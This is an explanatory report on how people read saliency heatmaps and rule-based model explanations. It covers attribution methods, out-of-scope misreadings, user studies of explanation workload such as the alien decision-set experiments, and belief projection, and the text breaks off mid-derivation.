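# How people interpret heatmaps and other machine explanations, and where they go wrong

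## What a heatmap shows and what the reader has to supply

In AI research, a heatmap colours each part of an input by its importance to a model's output. It is often called a saliency map. A heatmap over a photo that an image classifier has labelled "dog" might show red on the animal's head and very little on the lawn. The colours come from a *feature attribution*, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to one output. The parts can be pixels or patches of a photo, words in a sentence, or time points in a sensor recording.

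Engineers make heatmaps because nobody can follow the model's own computation. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs some ten billion arithmetic operations to classify a single picture. A printout of all those operations would explain the output completely, but nobody could use it. A heatmap instead reduces the whole computation to one coloured picture, and the reader has to draw conclusions about the model from it.

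### Hiding parts of a photo

The most direct way to get the scores is to cover part of the picture and see how the output changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct label at every position. Suppose a classifier gives a photo a score of 0.90 for "dog", on a scale from 0 to 1, and someone covers three parts of the photo in turn.

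| Part covered | "Dog" score | Importance (drop from 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | |
| Head | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Collar | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Grass | 0.88 | 0.02 |

Paint the head deep red, the collar pale orange and the grass almost nothing, and the heatmap is done.

The three importances add up to 0.67. They need not add up to 0.90, because the effect of covering one part depends on what else is visible. Suppose the score falls to 0.10 when the head and collar are both covered. Their combined importance is then 0.80, more than the 0.65 they total when measured separately, because the collar matters more when the head is covered.

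SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee (2017) propose in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, deals with this by averaging a part's contribution over all the orders in which one could add the parts to the picture. If $v(S)$ is the score when only the parts in the set $S$ are visible, and there are $n$ parts, then part $i$ gets

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

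where the sum runs over every set $S$ of the other parts. Leave the grass in place, so that only head and collar are in play, and there are just two orders. Added first, the head raises the score from 0.10 to 0.75; added second, it raises it from 0.40 to 0.90. The average is 0.575. The same sum for the collar gives 0.225, and the two scores now add up to exactly 0.80. So the head is worth 0.50 by one method and 0.575 by the other, for the same photo and the same model, and neither figure contains a mistake.

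LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), greys out many random combinations of patches, fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores, and takes each patch's coefficient as its importance. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses gradients instead of covering patches. It computes how fast the class score would change if each pixel changed very slightly, and keeps only the size of that change, so a bright pixel may push the score up or down. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) applies gradients to a late layer of the network, where the picture has shrunk to a stack of coarse grids. It weights each grid by its average effect on the class score, adds the grids up and discards negative values. In two of the networks the paper used, the result is a map of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches over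 the photo.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM are old methods, but *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches them. It describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at", which claims more than the gradient shows. The gradient measures only how much the network's output would change if that pixel changed slightly.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that these five methods do not measure a single quantity. Every method requires a choice about what it means for a part to be absent and what to compare the output with, and they conclude that no method is free of such assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In their view, asking which of two conflicting maps is correct is usually an ill-posed question.

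### What does not follow from the scores

The table shows only that, in this photo and with this kind of covering, hiding the head lowered the "dog" score by 0.50, hiding the collar lowered it by 0.15, and hiding the grass hardly lowered it at all. Readers tend to conclude much more than this from the table.

The test doesn't show that the network "recognised the ears", because the grey square covered the ears, eyes and muzzle together, and the drop can't be attributed to any one of them. Covering the ears alone might produce a drop of 0.40 or none at all. A finer map would narrow down the location but wouldn't show whether the network used shape, colour or texture. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that their own method, Grad-CAM, has a similar limit. Its map can easily locate the cat in a picture, but doesn't make clear why the network labels it "tiger cat" in particular.

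All the scores in the table are for "dog", so they don't show that the model would label the picture "cat" if the head were covered. With the head covered, "dog" scores 0.40, and if the scores for all labels sum to one, the other labels share the remaining 0.60. "Dog" may well still have the highest score. If it doesn't, the top label need not be an animal. When Zeiler and Fergus covered the face of a pomeranian but left the ball in the picture visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make the general point that a map computed for "why husky?" does not answer "why husky and not shih-tzu?". It may not answer "why dog?" either, since fur texture might separate the two breeds but be irrelevant to telling dogs from cats.

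The table comes from one photo, so it can't show that the model always uses heads. A dog photographed from behind has to get its score from something else. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they warned that an explanation can be accurate near one input and wrong about the model in general, because features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa. They proposed showing readers a selection of representative cases.

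Covering the grass lowers the score by 0.02 while the head is in full view. When the head is covered, the grass may be much of what keeps the score at 0.40. The table doesn't include a measurement of this, so readers can't conclude from it that the grass plays no part.

"A collar is a good sign of a dog" is a claim about the world rather than about the model. *Feature salience* (2026) describes a widespread assumption that highlighted features are informative for the task. In a picture, this would mean that the marked regions contain objects more common in one class than in another. The paper disputes that popular attribution methods warrant this assumption.

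Any of these conclusions could be true of the model, or of dogs. They are misreadings because the heatmap does not support them, and they are hard to spot because nothing on the screen contradicts them. Most are out-of-scope inferences, which are conclusions about something the explanation gives no information about. People draw them from other kinds of explanation too, including good ones. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants were good at interpreting what several kinds of truthful explanation stated but struggled to identify what the explanations left unspecified.

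### Where an error can enter

A reader can interpret a heatmap correctly and still end up with a false belief about the model, because the map itself may be wrong. The classifier in the example was presumably never trained on images of dogs with grey rectangles for heads, so the drop of 0.50 may reflect both the missing head and the added rectangle. Some methods also cannot represent certain behaviour at all. Ribeiro and colleagues give the case of a model that labels sepia-toned photos "retro", which no set of patches can explain because the tint is everywhere. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects worse cases from the literature. Some maps still look plausible after researchers have replaced the model's learned weights with random numbers, so looking plausible is no evidence that a map reflects what the model learned. Researchers have also altered maps at will without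 changing the predictions, and have found maps that shift under minor changes to the input.

*Faithfulness*, which some papers call correctness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to estimate it. The first is to remove parts of the input in order of their supposed importance and see how the prediction degrades, which should happen quickly if the map is right. The second is to build artificial data in which the decisive region is known and measure how far the map overlaps with it. Both methods are indirect, and they can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

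A faithful heatmap can still mislead because of how it is displayed. In the opening figure of their paper, Selvaraju and colleagues use red for strong evidence in the Grad-CAM panels and blue for it in the panels made by covering parts of the picture. A reader who skips the caption, which explains this, will read one set of panels backwards. Scaling can also mislead. If the software always shows the highest score in the deepest red, a photo in which the largest drop was 0.05 looks just like the one in which it was 0.50. Cut-offs hide lower-scoring areas altogether. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reproduces maps of a lighthouse that show only the most relevant 5% of the image. With a cut-off like that, the dog's collar could disappear from the map.

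A reader can draw any of the five conclusions above even from a faithful map in well-chosen colours. Baer and colleagues distinguish faithfulness, which is a property of the explanation, from understanding, which is a state of the user. Either can therefore occur without the other, and it takes experiments to find out how closely they are related in practice.

*See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) divides the reader's part into three stages, each of which depends on a different property of the explanation. In *perception*, the reader picks out the visual elements. This requires legibility, so strong contrast works better than pale yellow on white. In *comprehension*, the reader works out what those elements mean, which requires readability and some knowledge of the conventions, such as what red stands for. In *interpretation*, the reader connects that meaning to the model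 and works out why it produced this output. This requires an interpretable explanation and a reader who knows something about the model, the data and the method behind the map. In the paper's example, a photo of a tench (a freshwater fish), the reader first notices a red region in the middle, then recognizes that red marks relevance, and only then uses background knowledge to form a view of the model.

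In the dog photo, seeing the red patch is perception, and knowing that it stands for a large drop in the "dog" score is comprehension. A reader who then concludes "It recognised the ears" has completed both stages correctly and is at the third, interpretation. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that real readers go back and forth between stages, or guess. They tested the scheme on 455 people by changing only the colours. It still helps locate a fault, because a better palette can do little for a reader whose trouble begins at interpretation.

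### How to find out whether a reader has understood

Asking people whether they understood an explanation is a poor test, so researchers give them tasks. Two of the main ones go back to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. In *forward simulation*, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In the *counterfactual* task, the person also receives the output and says what would have to change for the model to give a different one. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, use an easier version in which one part of the input changes and the person says whether the output changes too. In this report, "counterfactual question" usually means this easier version. The paper also adds a *verification* task, in which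 the person checks whether a given output is consistent with the input and the explanation. It records accuracy, response time, and people's ratings of how easy the explanation was to use.

People can predict that a classifier will label a photo of a dog "dog" without looking at the heatmap, so a high forward-simulation score is little evidence by itself that the heatmap helped. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, therefore had a second group predict the classifier's label without a heatmap. Baer and colleagues replaced photographs with artificial time series, about which participants have no everyday knowledge.

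A heatmap gives the reader only colours, so it may not contain the answer to a counterfactual question, such as whether the label would still be "dog" with the collar covered. The table shows that it would, because "dog" scores 0.75, which is more than half of the total, so no other label can score higher. With the head covered, "dog" scores 0.40, and the table isn't enough to tell whether another label scores higher.

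Two other measures should be kept separate from these. Doshi-Velez and Kim also list the *binary forced choice*, in which people see two explanations and pick the better one, which records a preference. When people make decisions with a model's help, researchers can also measure *overreliance*, which is how often people accept a wrong output. Someone who knows the subject well can avoid overreliance without any idea of how the model works.

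Doshi-Velez and Kim sort all such evidence into three kinds. *Application-grounded* evaluation tests real users on their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the system. It is the most expensive kind and measures most directly what people want to know. *Human-grounded* evaluation, which includes forward simulation, gives people, often lay people, a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. *Functionally grounded* evaluation uses no people and computes a score, such as faithfulness, as a proxy for quality. They thought computed scores were most appropriate for types of explanation that experiments with people had already validated. According to Baer and colleagues, most work in machine learning and computer science relies on computed scores, and the link from those scores to human understanding remains largely untested. A heatmap method can therefore have strong scores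 before anyone has checked how people interpret its maps.

### Four views of where the fault lies

Researchers attribute readers' difficulties with machine explanations to four different causes. Lage and colleagues look at workload, since an explanation can contain more lines, terms and newly defined concepts than a reader can handle quickly and accurately. Yang and colleagues hold that people expect the model to decide as they would themselves, and judge a heatmap by comparing it with the one they would have drawn. Müller considers missing information a central limitation, because a heatmap can show which parts of the image the model used but not how it used them. The fourth proposed cause is a poor match between explanation and task. Elisha and colleagues, for example, object that people use a map made for one question to answer another.

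## The view that explanations demand too much work of the reader

Reading an explanation takes mental effort. The reader has to find the part that applies to the case, remember it while looking something else up, and combine the two. A reader who runs out of time or attention halfway through will guess, or settle for the first conclusion that looks right. On this view, many misreadings happen this way, and designers can prevent them by making explanations easier to read.

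Psychologists measured such limits long before researchers tried to explain neural networks. George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory, the short-term store for what they are currently thinking about. An item can be a group of smaller ones, so the nine letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember separately but easy to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Later work found that concepts with more complicated logical definitions are harder to learn. People can also spot an object at a glance if it differs from its neighbours in one feature, but have to check objects one by one if only a combination of features sets it apart. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) use these findings to decide which kinds of complexity might slow a reader down.

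Designers need to know how much each kind of complexity slows readers, because simplifying a model can make it less accurate. Engineers who train a rule-based model can penalize every extra rule so that training produces a shorter model. But a model with too few rules may predict badly, and if engineers are using the rules to approximate a neural network, a short list will approximate it less faithfully. Five rules are easier to follow than 5,000, but it is much less obvious whether a designer should first cut the number of rules, their length, or the new terms they introduce. If the effects on readers are consistent enough, experiments can measure them in seconds of reading time, and designers of quite different systems can use the same figures.

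### One alien, three questions

The main attempt to measure how much work explanations demand is an experiment that Lage and colleagues published in 2019, both in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* and in the shorter conference paper above. It used decision sets rather than heatmaps. A decision set is an explanation made of if-then rules, each linking conditions on the input to an output. Here is a small one in the style of the experiment, describing what one alien likes to eat.

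| Line | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | humming or pacing | restless |
| 2 | restless and raining | grains or fruit |
| 3 | restless and sunny | vegetables |
| 4 | sleepy and raining | dairy |

A separate list classifies rice as a grain, a pear as a fruit, and so on. Suppose it is raining and the alien is pacing.

In forward simulation, the reader works out what the alien should get. Pacing makes the alien restless (line 1), and when it is restless and the weather is rainy, it should get grains or fruit (line 2), so either rice or a pear would be correct.

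In the verification task, the reader learns that the system recommends a pear and must say whether the alien will be satisfied. The reader takes the same two steps, looks up "pear", finds that it is a fruit, and answers yes.

The *counterfactual question* is whether the alien's satisfaction with the pear would change if it were sunny. In that case line 3 would apply, which requires vegetables, so the pear would no longer satisfy the alien and the answer is yes. To answer, the reader has to judge the pear twice and compare the results. If the recommendation had been cheese, the answer would be no, because cheese fails under both line 2, which applied originally, and line 3.

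"Restless" is a *cognitive chunk*, a newly defined concept that a reader must hold in mind to use the explanation. Deleting line 1 and replacing "restless" with "humming or pacing" in lines 2 and 3 would remove the chunk without changing what the decision set means. That would leave three lines, two of them longer than before. "Raining" occurs in two lines, so a reader who scans for it will also find line 4, which is irrelevant here.

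Lage and colleagues varied the size of the decision set in one experiment (2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each output). In another, they varied the number of cognitive chunks (1, 3 or 5) and whether the chunks had names, and in a third, how often the observed conditions recurred in the rules (2 to 5 times). They ran each experiment with the same logical structure in two domains: recipes, where a mistake means an unpleasant meal, and prescriptions, where a mistake could kill the patient. The recipes and prescriptions were for aliens, so that participants could not rely on existing opinions about what makes a good one. Each question concerned a different alien, so that participants would not carry preferences over from one question to the next.

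The researchers recruited 150 people for each of the six experiments through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of these 900 people, 367 remained in the analysis. Each person took part in one experiment and answered all three types of question. The instructions prioritized accuracy over speed.

### What the extra complexity cost

The table gives the estimated change in response time, counting only correct answers.

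| Change to the decision set | Clinical | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| One more cognitive chunk | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Chunks left unnamed instead of named | −13.0 s | −7.9 s |
| One more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more term in each output | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +1.9 s (not significant) | +0.9 s (not significant) |

Going from one chunk to five therefore added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine. Repetition showed no clear effect, though engineers had been putting effort into decision sets whose rules overlap as little as possible. Lage and colleagues suggest that engineers worry more about length and how they introduce new concepts.

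The six-to-one ratio between chunks and lines should be interpreted with care, though, because it partly compares work that readers couldn't avoid with text that they could skip. To stop readers from skimming, the researchers made every chunk necessary to reach the right answer. But someone looking for the rule that applies can skip many of the lines in a ten-line set.

People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when chunks were left unnamed, with the long clause kept in the rule. The researchers had expected names to help, since a name replaces a long clause with a single word. The sets contained three chunks on average, so naming added very roughly three to four seconds per chunk, more than an extra line did. Lage and colleagues suspect that people would rather work through one long line than look up a definition in one place and use it in another. They also suggest testing whether familiarity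 with the concept matters. Miller's example gives a reason to think it does, because "CIA" saves effort only for someone who already knows what it is, and nobody in the experiment had seen this definition of "restless" before.

None of the changes to the decision sets had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The type of question did. In the clinical experiment on size, the coefficient for counterfactual questions was −1.41 compared with forward simulation. That number is on the log-odds scale, so it needs converting. Assume that people get 95% of the simulation questions right. The odds of a correct answer are then 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the coefficient shrinks them:

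$$19\times e^{-1.41}\approx 4.64,\qquad \frac{4.64}{1+4.64}\approx 0.82.$$

Accuracy falls from 95% to about 82%, which more than triples the errors. Across the six experiments the coefficient ranged from −0.37 to −1.70, which would lower 95% accuracy to between 93% and 78%. The smallest effect, −0.37, was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Counterfactual questions also took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions. Lage and colleagues think people simulated the model first and then did the rest, which fits the example above, where the reader has to judge the pear twice.

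Complexity made people slower but not less accurate, so this result doesn't directly explain misreadings. Lage and colleagues attribute it to their instructions, which led people to put accuracy first and slow down on harder questions. In pilot studies, accuracy was much lower when people were asked to answer quickly or within a time limit, because they preferred a guess to no answer. This plausibly links effort to error, and a doctor with a full waiting room is closer to the pilot conditions than to the main ones. But the main experiments set no time limit, so they don't show which kinds of complexity would cause the most errors under one.

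### Weak points in the measurements

To enter the analysis, a participant had to answer all three practice questions correctly in either of two attempts. This rule accounted for all but six of the 533 people excluded, and those six had taken more than five minutes on a single question. The accuracy figures therefore describe people who could already do the task, and they understate how often an ordinary reader would go wrong. Lage and colleagues explain the exclusions differently in their two 2019 papers. In the longer one, they write that the filter caught people who were rushing through to get paid. In the conference version, they write that the tasks were probably too hard for lay people, since they had designed them for expert users. If the second explanation is right, the failure of over half the recruits in the practice may be the most important result for the workload view.

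Participants received a flat $3 and took 19.42 minutes on average, so they earned about $9.30 an hour, or more if they finished faster. They rated the slower questions as harder, but the researchers caution that such ratings may partly reflect the lower rate of pay.

The text of both papers also doesn't match their tables. According to the text, the number of lines and of output terms significantly affected response time only in the recipe domain. In the table, the p-values for lines are 0.000014 in the clinical domain and 0.003 in the recipe domain. The significance threshold, corrected for 66 tests, is about 0.0008, so only the clinical result is significant. The text and table disagree in the same way in two other places, so somebody probably swapped the labels. The mismatch matters little because the estimated effects are nearly the same size in both domains. A more serious limitation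 is that the researchers hand-wrote only one decision set for each combination of conditions, so a quirk in one set of rules could be mistaken for an effect of its length.

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports an earlier version of the experiment, with quite different figures. It asked only verification questions and analysed data from 452 of 600 recruits. As in 2019, people answered faster when chunks were unnamed, here by 12 to 15 seconds. But each extra line added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, about three times as much as in 2019. Each extra chunk added 4.6 seconds in the clinical domain and 8.4 in the recipe domain, only about one and a half to two times as much as a line. Repetition had no significant effect in 2019, but in the earlier study each repetition added a significant 2.4 seconds in the recipe domain. The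 effects generally run in the same direction in both studies, but a designer couldn't rely on the exact times.

The 2018 study also found small, mixed effects on accuracy. In the clinical domain, longer decision sets made people slightly less accurate, while additional cognitive chunks made them slightly more accurate. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of difficulty force people to think more slowly and carefully. If so, making an explanation easier could occasionally lead people to concentrate less.

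Response time is an imperfect measure of effort. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) does not treat page time as a measure of cognitive load, because its timer kept running while people entered ratings and did not detect whether they had switched to another tab. Lage and colleagues avoided the first problem by stopping the clock before the ratings. Time also does not predict accuracy well. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people used explanations to identify an AI agent's goal, and the correlation between their total time and their accuracy was 0.325, which means that differences in time accounted for about a tenth of the differences in accuracy.

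### Clear models whose mistakes people missed

The work of reading an explanation can also cause errors by drawing attention away from the case itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some people saw a model with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others saw one with eight. Some saw the multipliers, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and others saw a black box with the multipliers hidden. The predictions were the same for everyone on nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

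In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those with the clear two-feature model guessed its predictions best, as the workload view would suggest. A later analysis found that those with the clear eight-feature model guessed worst, behind even people who could not see inside the model.

The last apartments in the test had odd layouts. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it, adding $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who saw the multipliers stayed closer to the inflated price than people with a black box, even though the multipliers should have made the mistake easier to catch. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels. This form of overreliance occurred in the conditions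 that designers would have picked as the most interpretable.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload made people overlook the strange layout because they were busy with the numbers. In the third experiment, participants priced all the apartments themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of clear models disappeared. In the fourth, half the participants saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People with the clear model again corrected less when there was no warning, but when there was one, people with and without the clear model did not differ significantly.

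The warning shows that people could correct the mistake once they noticed the layout, but it doesn't show that they had too much to read. The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, so the people said to be overloaded were looking at a very short formula. The researchers had left out the eight-feature version because the number of features had seemed to make little difference to whether people caught mistakes. If overload is the right explanation, it can't depend only on how much is on the screen. Even a short formula may draw attention away from the apartment. Or people who can follow a calculation may stop asking whether it makes sense, which would be a problem of trust rather than workload.

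Other evidence links workload to reliance more directly, though it concerns the complexity of the task rather than of the explanation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) describes earlier studies in which four variables counted as low complexity and twelve as high. People relied more on the AI as complexity increased, which the survey attributes to their wanting to reduce their mental workload.

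### Fuller explanations that people understood better

If effort were the main obstacle, the shortest accurate explanation should usually work best. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) expected something close to that in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*. They built a music recommender that found listeners with similar tastes, took artists from those listeners' collections, and used 100 decision trees to choose songs by those artists. Seventeen people without a computing background listened to the recommendations and received explanations on paper. The researchers varied how accurately the explanations described the system and how much of it they covered. The least accurate version replaced the 100 trees with a single rule about one feature, such as loudness.

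The researchers scored each person's understanding by subtracting the number of incorrect statements they made about the recommender from the number of correct ones, then converting the result to a 0-to-10 scale. People given the fullest and most truthful explanations took three of the top four scores, and most of the middle group scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest and most truthful explanations to overwhelm people and the middle version to be the best compromise. People given a detailed, truthful account of only part of the system also scored poorly. They never received the diagram of how everything fitted together, and the researchers suspect that the complicated song sheets took up most of their attention.

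The study split only 17 people into four groups, too few to measure an effect reliably, so its results are just a reason for doubt. A researcher also sat with each participant and asked about every song, which probably made people read more than they would have at home. Still, the study shows that shortening an explanation can backfire by leaving readers to work out what is missing. The single-rule explanation was short, but some people found it hard to believe. One participant couldn't understand why it was always based on loudness instead of energy or anything else.

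Defenders of the workload view can accept this, because their concern is effort rather than length. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* separates the two. People who could open up the details step by step took in much more content than people who got only a summary, but reported about the same mental load. Presenting the same details all at once did not consistently help people criticise the explanation better than a summary did. Very short explanations can also make mistakes harder to catch. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) cites an experiment by Friedman and colleagues in which medium-length explanations written by language models helped people detect faulty reasoning better than shorter or longer ones.

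### From rules to heatmaps

Most of the numbers above can't be applied to heatmaps. A heatmap has no lines to count or definitions to look up, and readers can take in much of it at once. A decision set also contains everything the reader needs to answer all three types of question. In the alien experiments, the decision set was the system itself, so it was certain to be faithful. As the dog photo showed, a heatmap may not contain the answer to a counterfactual question, however hard the reader studies it.

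A few of the findings are more likely to apply to heatmaps. Counterfactual questions required an extra round of reasoning, and using colours probably wouldn't change that. The extra effort required by new concepts may also apply, because every heatmap introduces one. The reader must remember a definition such as "Red means that the 'dog' score drops a lot when a grey square covers this part" while looking at the picture. A reader who remembers only that red means "important" has less to keep in mind but is more likely to draw a wrong conclusion.

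It is less clear what the equivalent of "one more line" could be for a heatmap. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) proposes two candidates, the irregularity of the highlighted shape and the *entropy* of the map, which is low when the importance is concentrated in a few regions and high when it is spread out. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of methods for object detection, uses *sparsity*, the highest value in the map divided by the average. It links sparse maps to "cognitive relief", but it assumes this link and does not test it. The dog photo shows why the assumption is risky. With importances of 0.50, 0.15 and 0.02 for the head, collar and grass, sparsity is about 2.2. Setting the collar and grass to zero raises it to 3. The map is then easier to look at, but it no longer shows the collar, which did affect the score.

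*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared rules with explanations that list a weight for each feature, which are closer to heatmaps. In the main study, 340 people predicted how a model would classify wines or mushrooms, and also tried to change one attribute so that the classification would flip. Some saw weights, some saw rules in the form of a decision tree, and some saw both. People again did worse at flipping the classification than at predicting it. Neither format was easier in general. Weights helped most with the wines, whose attributes had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with the mushrooms, whose attributes had nonlinear effects.

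The trees had a particular weakness. People could read them well enough, but had trouble recalling them once they were gone from the screen. Rawshan and colleagues account for this with a standard model of memory, in which the chance of recalling an item depends on its activation,

$$A=\ln\Bigl(\sum_j \Delta t_j^{-1/2}\Bigr)-m+\varepsilon,$$

where $\Delta t_j$ is the time since the reader's $j$-th use of the item, $m$ counts mismatches with what the reader is trying to recall, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The item comes to mind only if $A$ is above a threshold. Leaving out mismatches and noise, something read once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of −2.3. Had the reader used it four times around then, the figure would be −0.9. In this model a weight takes up a single item per attribute, whereas each branching point of a tree needs separate items for its attribute, its cut-off value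 and the branches that leave it. One participant remembered a cut-off as 0.56 when it should have been 0.72, and that was enough to send the reasoning down the wrong branch.

Interviews with 24 students showed how people save effort. Many ignored the exact weights and used only their signs, reasoning that a high value on a positive attribute pushes the answer one way. Some looked only at the one or two attributes with the largest effects. On counterfactual questions, some repeated whatever change they had made earlier, which was the least effective strategy in the main study. The workload view predicts these shortcuts, which resemble how people look at the reddest patch of a heatmap and ignore the rest.

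Fewer features would not necessarily mean fewer mistakes. *CoAX* (2026) uses a computer model to simulate people reading feature attributions. Making the simulated readers more forgetful lowered their accuracy, but the number of features they paid attention to had no consistent effect. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites earlier research on explanations made of concepts such as "wings" or "water", in which accuracy was highest with at most eight concepts per explanation. That is close to Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, but it may be a coincidence, since people who can see a list do not have to memorise it.

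The clearest sign that workload isn't the whole problem with visual explanations comes from *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), which tested heatmaps and other visual explanations on nearly 1,000 people. Some of the explanations overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so the researchers simplified them. One was a decision tree with 511 branching points, which they cut down until participants had to make only the last two decisions themselves. Even after such simplifications, people found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they had to pick the correct prediction out of four from the explanations, they were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

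### What readers already believe

Lage and colleagues deliberately designed the alien experiments to exclude opinions about the subject, which real readers always have. This made their measurements cleaner, but it also means their results can't show how much harm such opinions do. If people read a heatmap according to how they themselves recognise a dog, as Yang and colleagues hold, a shorter explanation won't prevent that. Someone can read a map with a single red patch on the dog's head in a second and come away just as sure that the model "recognised the ears".

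In the music study, every participant at some point made an out-of-scope inference, assuming that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice. They all had a sheet that listed every input. One woman asked whether the computer also took the lyrics into account, even though the explanation in front of her was complete and she had read the sheet several times.

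Defenders of the workload view could reply that people may fall back on their beliefs when reading an explanation takes too much effort. Checking a list for something that isn't there is tedious, and it is quicker to assume that a music recommender listens to music roughly as people do. The woman was able to work out from the sheet that lyrics probably played no part, but she went back to it only after the researcher declined to answer the question about them.

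Researchers could test this reply by taking the alien decision sets, replacing the aliens with people, and including some rules that go against common sense, such as one that recommends soup on the hottest days. They could then vary the number of lines and cognitive chunks as before. If readers rely on their beliefs only to save effort, they should follow the odd rules correctly when the set is very short and go back to common sense as it gets longer. If they recommend ice cream even when the set has only two lines, reducing the work further would probably not help much, because two lines take little effort to read.

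## The view that readers fill in the model's reasoning with their own

*Belief projection* is a reader's assumption that the model reasons and decides as the reader would. For example, someone may see red on a dog's head in a heatmap and conclude that the network recognised the ears. The strong form of the view is that projection causes most misreadings, because the heatmap shows only locations and readers supply the reasoning themselves.

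This view can explain why people misread even simple maps. Suppose a photo shows a dog next to a tennis ball, and a network labels it "dog" mainly because of the ball, having learned from many photos of dogs playing with balls. A faithful map would have one red patch, on the ball. People wouldn't normally point to a ball to justify calling something a dog, so readers conclude that the network's answer was "tennis ball". The map is already simple and faithful, so neither complexity nor inaccuracy explains the mistake. The workload view predicts that people make more mistakes when there is more to read, while the projection view also predicts which mistake they will make.

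Yang and colleagues base their version on research into how people understand each other. People often predict what others will do by imagining themselves in the same situation, and if they know nothing about someone's preferences, they start by assuming that the person shares their own. Other experiments have found that people treat computers as social beings and attribute personalities to them. Yang and colleagues therefore expect people to make the same starting assumption about an image classifier.

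### The theory, step by step

The theory describes a reader who sees a photo and a heatmap and has to say which of two labels the network chose, such as "dog" or "tennis ball" for the photo of the dog and the ball.

Before seeing the map, the reader has an expectation, which the theory calls the *prior*. Because of projection, the prior favours the label the reader would have chosen. For example, the reader might give "dog" a probability of 0.7 and "tennis ball" 0.3.

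The reader then compares the map on the screen with the map that they would have drawn to justify each label. Yang and colleagues measure the resemblance with cosine similarity,

$$\text{sim}=\frac{\sum_i e_i\,e_i^P}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (e_i^P)^2}},$$

where $e_i$ is the value of pixel $i$ in the displayed map and $e_i^P$ is its value in the reader's own map. The result is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap at all. With four regions instead of thousands of pixels, the calculation might look like this:

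| Region | Displayed map | Reader's map for "tennis ball" | Reader's map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Grass | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog's head | 0.37 | 0 | 1 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Similarity to displayed map** | | **0.80** | **0.30** |

The next step turns each similarity into a *likelihood*, which stands for how likely the reader would be to give this map as an explanation for that label:

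$$p(\text{map}\mid\text{label})=\lambda\,e^{-\lambda(1-\text{sim})}.$$

The exponential comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found in 1987 that people's tendency to treat two things alike falls off roughly exponentially as the things become less similar. The decay rate $\lambda$ sets how steep the fall is, and is the theory's only number that the researchers had to fit to their data. With $\lambda=4$, the likelihood is $4e^{-0.8}\approx1.80$ for "tennis ball" and $4e^{-2.8}\approx0.24$ for "dog".

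Bayes' rule combines the prior with the likelihoods:

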